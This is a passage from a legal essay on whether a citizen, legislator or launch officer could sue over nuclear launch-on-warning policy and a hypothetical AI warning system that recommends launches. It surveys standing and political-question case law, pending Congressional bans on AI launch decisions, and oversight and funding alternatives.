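The Pentagon's directive would not help a plaintiff much either. It governs weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, so it probably does not cover a warning computer that only gives advice. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump ordered a revision by early September 2026. A plaintiff would first have to check which version applied.

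The law that requires ICBMs to stay on alert would hurt a new challenger, because the government could now cite it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) describes the rule as an existing prohibition that the Senate committee wants to reinforce. The law doesn't fully answer Johnson's claim about Congress, because a missile can be on alert without anyone planning to fire it on a warning. But it is much better evidence of approval than the spending the government cited in 1985.

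International promises are an even weaker basis for a lawsuit. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the Biden–Xi agreement as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, is probably right about the consensus, but the agreement is not a treaty, and no American court would enforce it. Such promises are also easy to drop. The State Department included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, then left it out of the final text that November.

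### The proposed ban

Members of Congress have tried several times to turn the policy into a prohibition. According to Common Dreams, a bipartisan group introduced a bill in 2023 to bar AI from making "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The bill did not pass. A later attempt would leave the decision solely with the Commander in Chief, according to *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office.

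The most promising basis for a similar challenge is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished the draft on 10 June and largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill would create a legal duty by providing that the Secretary of Defense "may not use" autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon".

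It is less clear whether the ban would cover a program that recommends a launch. A government lawyer would argue that the President makes the decision and the program only informs it. A challenger could reply that the senators wrote "use for the decision", which is broader than "make the decision", since a general who consults a map is using it for his decision. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, which suggests that it wanted a narrow rule. The bill exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", which might include a warning computer, from its testing and review requirements, but not from the ban. However, the bill gives no private person an express right to sue.

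The draft was still some way from becoming law that autumn. On 14 July, a Senate motion to take up the bill won by 50 votes to 46 but fell short of the sixty it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the committee's text with a version the House had passed, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House markup was less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and preserve "existing human command responsibility for the use of force", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

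### Political questions after *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*

In the 2012 passport case, the lower courts thought the plaintiff, a boy born in Jerusalem, was asking them to set American policy on the city. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that they only had to decide whether Congress's passport law was constitutional, which is ordinary work for judges. He called the political question doctrine a narrow exception and defined it by only two of the six signs in *Baker v. Carr*: that the Constitution commits the issue to another branch, and that judges have no workable standard.

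Roberts left out a court's need to make a policy choice before it can decide the case, the sign of a political question that had most troubled the judges at Johnson's 1985 hearing. A government lawyer could still argue that courts should not rule on deterrence, but would have to show that the Constitution assigns the whole issue to Congress and the President or that no legal standard exists for deciding it.

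The plaintiff in *Zivotofsky* had an advantage over Johnson because he relied on a statute that gave him a specific right. He won the right to a hearing but lost the case in 2015. The Court held that only the President can recognise a foreign government's authority over territory, so Congress could not make the State Department contradict the President on a passport.

Lower courts have also continued to dismiss military cases. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the families of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. They argued that *Zivotofsky* had narrowed the doctrine, but the appeals court in Washington found that it did not help them and held that judges could not second-guess a decision to use lethal force against a target. Johnson's claim about Congress would have been easier to distinguish from *Jaber*, because it concerned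 who must authorise a war rather than whether a particular attack was wise.

Johnson's claim about the President would be harder to bring now than in 1988. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to decide challenges to voting districts drawn to favour one party. The majority accepted that the practice could be unjust, but found no legal standard for how much partisanship is too much. A government lawyer could argue that there is also no legal standard for how many minutes a President needs to make a decision.

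### Suing over harm that has not happened

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is probably the worst modern precedent for someone in Johnson's position. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a long chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. It also held that the money they had spent to avoid interception did not give them standing, because the harm was too speculative.

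An accidental nuclear war would require a similar chain of errors and decisions. But the Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, a lower standard. In 2021 it confirmed that a person can ask for a court order to prevent future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

The 2021 case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, involved false alerts from a computer. A credit agency had compared customers with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by name alone, and marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the alerts in their files. On that reasoning, a false missile warning that officers reject within minutes has injured no member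 of the public.

Other Supreme Court decisions would be more helpful to a challenger. Judge Robert Beezer rejected Johnson's fear as grounds for a lawsuit partly because everyone shared it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court said that a widely shared injury can still support a lawsuit if it is concrete, as when a mass accident harms many people in the same way. In *Bond v. United States* (2011), it let a woman charged under a chemical weapons law argue that Congress had exceeded its powers, and said that an injured person may also rely on the separation of powers. Johnson could therefore have defended the powers of Congress and the President if he had first shown an injury of his own.

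The most useful sentence for a plaintiff like Johnson is in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the state sued over the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that a ruling that reduced the risk only slightly would be enough for the state to sue. But Massachusetts was already losing coastline, Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency's decision, and the Court said it was treating a state more generously than a private person.

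How small a risk can be and still support a lawsuit depends on the court. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert put the added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. If a new warning system added a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of accidental war, and such a war would kill half the people where the plaintiff lives, her added risk of death would be 1 in 200,000 a year, or about 1 in 5,000 over forty years. That is forty times the cancer risk the court accepted, and the harm is much worse.

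The environmental group, though, had nearly half a million members, so the judges could expect two to four of them to get cancer because of the rule. With the invented figures, there is a 1 in 2,500 chance over forty years that nuclear war kills a large share of any group's members together, and otherwise none die. That chance is the same however large the group is. Scientists can also estimate skin cancer from ozone loss, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of accidental war that way.

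Johnson's argument from *SCRAP*, that nobody could sue if he could not, would have little chance today. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that kind of reasoning in 2024, when doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug challenged the drug's approval. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called it the "if not us, who?" argument and said the Court had long refused to accept it.

### A hypothetical suit over an AI warning system

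Suppose the Air Force installs a program that combines satellite and radar data, estimates the probability of an attack, and recommends a response. During an alert, the program might display a 97 percent probability of attack and recommend that the President launch within six minutes, though he must still give the order. Officials publicly confirm that the program exists but classify its error rate.

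The example is plausible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment, as a hazard. If experiments showed that officers using the program usually accepted its false warnings, a plaintiff would have better evidence than Johnson had about what people could judge in a few minutes.

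**A citizen** would allege that the program increases her risk of dying in an accidental war. Under *Clapper*, a judge would probably dismiss the suit at this point because the citizen would have to predict how officers and a President would respond to an error nobody has yet seen.

If the judge let her continue, she would have to prove the risk, and secrecy would be a serious obstacle. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already identified it. The government could likewise refuse to confirm details of the warning program that newspapers had published. She could still quote official statements. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving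 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he was writing about military AI in general, not nuclear warning.

A challenger could borrow a legal standard from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute about fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court held that the official who sets the fees must personally consider the evidence, and summarised the rule as "the one who decides must hear." A President who approved a recommendation without considering any evidence would break such a rule. But *Morgan* concerned formal hearings, and the Court let officials rely on assistants to sift the evidence. When the case returned in 1941, the Court added that judges should not question an official about how he had reached his decision. The rule would therefore prohibit a system that excluded the President completely, but probably not one that gave him six minutes and a high-confidence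 estimate.

Getting a remedy would also be difficult. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. That restriction alone would not defeat the plaintiff, because the Court recognised that some orders unavoidably help others. If a judge orders a man to turn off his loud music, all his neighbours benefit. Similarly, nobody can switch off a warning system for only one citizen.

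*Juliana v. United States* (2020) would be a bigger problem, at least in the Ninth Circuit. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government over climate change, and the court accepted that some of them had suffered concrete injuries and that federal policies had contributed to those injuries. It dismissed the suit because no order within a court's power was likely to fix the problem and a declaration alone would not help. A judge could likewise find that declaring a nuclear warning program unconstitutional would not help.

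A member of Congress who sued would allege that the program lets the executive start a war without her vote. The main obstacle is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which six members challenged a law that let the President cancel individual spending items. The Supreme Court ruled that a loss of power shared by all of Congress did not injure them personally.

In 2000, the appeals court in Washington applied *Raines* to a war. Representative Tom Campbell and other members had sued President Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia. The House had refused to declare war and had tied 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting the air campaign, but it had also voted against withdrawal, and Congress had provided money. The court held that the members lacked standing because Congress could have passed a law forbidding the bombing. A judge could rule the same way in the AI case, especially while the Senate committee's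 ban is still a bill.

A senator might obtain proof more easily than a private citizen because she can ask for classified briefings, but she might not be able to use in court what she learned. She would best meet the legal standard by claiming only that Congress must authorise any standing plan to launch on a warning. A judge could resolve that question about the division of powers without calculating the minutes available for a launch decision. The senator could ask the court to declare that the Pentagon needs a statute for such a plan.

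A senator would have a better chance if Congress as a whole had acted. In 1990, when 54 members sued over the coming war with Iraq, a trial judge thought he could in principle decide whether the President needed Congress's approval, but refused to do so until a majority of Congress took a position. In 2020 an appeals court went further and let the House sue over its claim that the President had spent money on a border wall without approval. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling the next year because the dispute had ended. If Congress banned AI from launch decisions and the Pentagon ignored the ban, a suit authorised by either house would be much stronger than one brought by a single senator.

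Of the three possible plaintiffs, a launch officer would have the strongest claim of injury. When the Ninth Circuit rejected the reservists' suit over the Vietnam War in 1972, it said that someone under orders to go to war should be the one to sue. A launch officer on duty already has orders to launch if a valid message arrives. If she said she would refuse any launch based on an AI recommendation, the Air Force could discipline her or end her career.

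She might not have to disobey an order before suing, because the Supreme Court has allowed people to challenge a law before breaking it if they face a credible threat of prosecution. But an emergency action message does not include the evidence behind it, so she could never tell which orders to refuse. She would have to object to every launch order while the program was running, and the Air Force would probably take her off duty at once.

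Her removal would be a concrete injury, but judges give the military great freedom in managing its own staff. Four months before Beezer's ruling, the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance to a labourer at a Trident submarine base.

She would know more about launch procedures than the citizen but might know nothing about the warning software, which other officers use elsewhere. The legal standard would also change, because military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal. *Little v. Barreme* (1804) gives her some support. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, explains that a Navy captain captured a ship on the President's orders, but Congress had authorised captures only in different circumstances. The Supreme Court made the captain pay damages.

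In 2016 an Army captain relied on *Little* in a lawsuit arguing that Congress had not authorised the war against the Islamic State. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he faced no real risk of punishment for obeying orders, and she added that it raised a political question. An appeals court later declared the case moot. In *Little*, Congress had set a limit that the naval captain broke, and the missile officer would need a similar statute.

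If she won, a court could order the Air Force to reinstate her or excuse her from launch duty. This would be more plausible than an order to switch off a warning system because it is much less intrusive. But although she would have the clearest injury of the possible plaintiffs, her remedy would do the least to reduce the danger, since the program would continue with another officer in her place.

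### Other ways to challenge an AI warning system

If the Senate committee's ban became law, a plaintiff could try to enforce it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside final decisions of federal agencies that are contrary to law. The court would then be interpreting the words "use" and "decision" in a statute rather than considering a constitutional argument about command, so *Zivotofsky* would help the plaintiff much more. The plaintiff would still need to show an injury, because Congress cannot give everyone standing merely by making something illegal.

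Environmental suits have become less attractive. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on which effects to study. Installing new software in an existing command post would also have little effect on the environment.

A request for documents avoids the problem of standing. Anyone can ask for government records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, because the refusal is itself an injury. Even military records can sometimes be obtained this way. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state and wanted maps showing how far an explosion there might spread. The Navy had withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules, which the Court held did not cover the maps. But the Court noted that the Navy could use other exemptions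 or classify the maps.

An agency can withhold properly classified information and can sometimes refuse to say whether a record exists. A request about the hypothetical program might produce testing policies or contracts, but probably not the false alarm rate. That rate might not become public for decades, as happened with Reagan's 1981 directive.

Congress can do more by controlling funding. In September 1988, three months after Johnson lost, it barred federal agencies from funding command systems that would let certain missile defences open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". That law concerned defensive weapons, but it shows that Congress can make binding rules about human control. Congress could also refuse to fund an AI warning program until independent testers had measured how often officers accept its errors.

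Smaller conditions can also work. In the 2027 draft, the Senate committee proposed withholding 15 percent of the Air Force Secretary's travel budget until the Air Force delivers a strategy for maintaining its Minuteman missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the committee used a similar restriction to obtain a report on space-based interceptors. A judge could not devise such a penalty, and Congress can impose one without anyone having to prove an injury.

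Congressional oversight is weaker than a lawsuit but easier to start. Besides the notices of waivers, Congress requires annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029 and a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver can last longer than the Pentagon predicted without triggering another notice. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered the directive revised, asking how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A letter like this creates a public record, but Hegseth can give a poor answer without breaking any law.

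Johnson faced a lack of records of computer errors. The Senate committee's draft would help with this problem by creating a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that AI systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

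### The case for leaving the decision to Congress and the President

Many people who fear automated launch decisions might still prefer that judges not rule on them. A judge weighing the risk of an accident against the value of deterrence would see only the evidence the two parties chose to present. Members of Congress can hear from rival experts, receive secret briefings over several years, and lose an election if voters think they chose badly.

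A constitutional ruling is also hard to correct. If a court held in 2027 that no President may act on an AI-assessed warning, and by 2032 such systems were much better than officers at recognising false alarms, Congress could not repeal the ruling. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that even a statute on autonomous weapons should perhaps expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider it. Courts have no comparable way to set an expiry date for a constitutional ruling.

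A judge who forbids launch on warning would also be overruling elected officials on how to defend the country if Congress has required ICBMs to stay on alert and has declined to restrict the practice. The order might come during a crisis, when a foreign government could misread it.

These are good reasons for judges not to design nuclear procedures. They are weaker reasons for judges never to ask whether Congress authorised those procedures, because the political process works poorly when officials keep the relevant facts secret. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the opinion dismissing the *Jaber* suit, thought precedent prevented her court from stepping in, but she added a separate opinion complaining that "congressional oversight is a joke".

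Ruhl similarly argues that Presidents have been able to take over the power to start wars because Congress has stayed silent and the courts have retreated. He cites Trump's attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026, which Congress had not authorised. Yet his proposals are mainly for Congress, and the one he stresses most is strengthening the War Powers Resolution. For AI warning systems, the most practical reform would combine the two approaches. Congress could ban any launch unless an authorised person has independently judged it to be justified, and the same law could give officers the right to sue if they are punished for insisting on that judgment.
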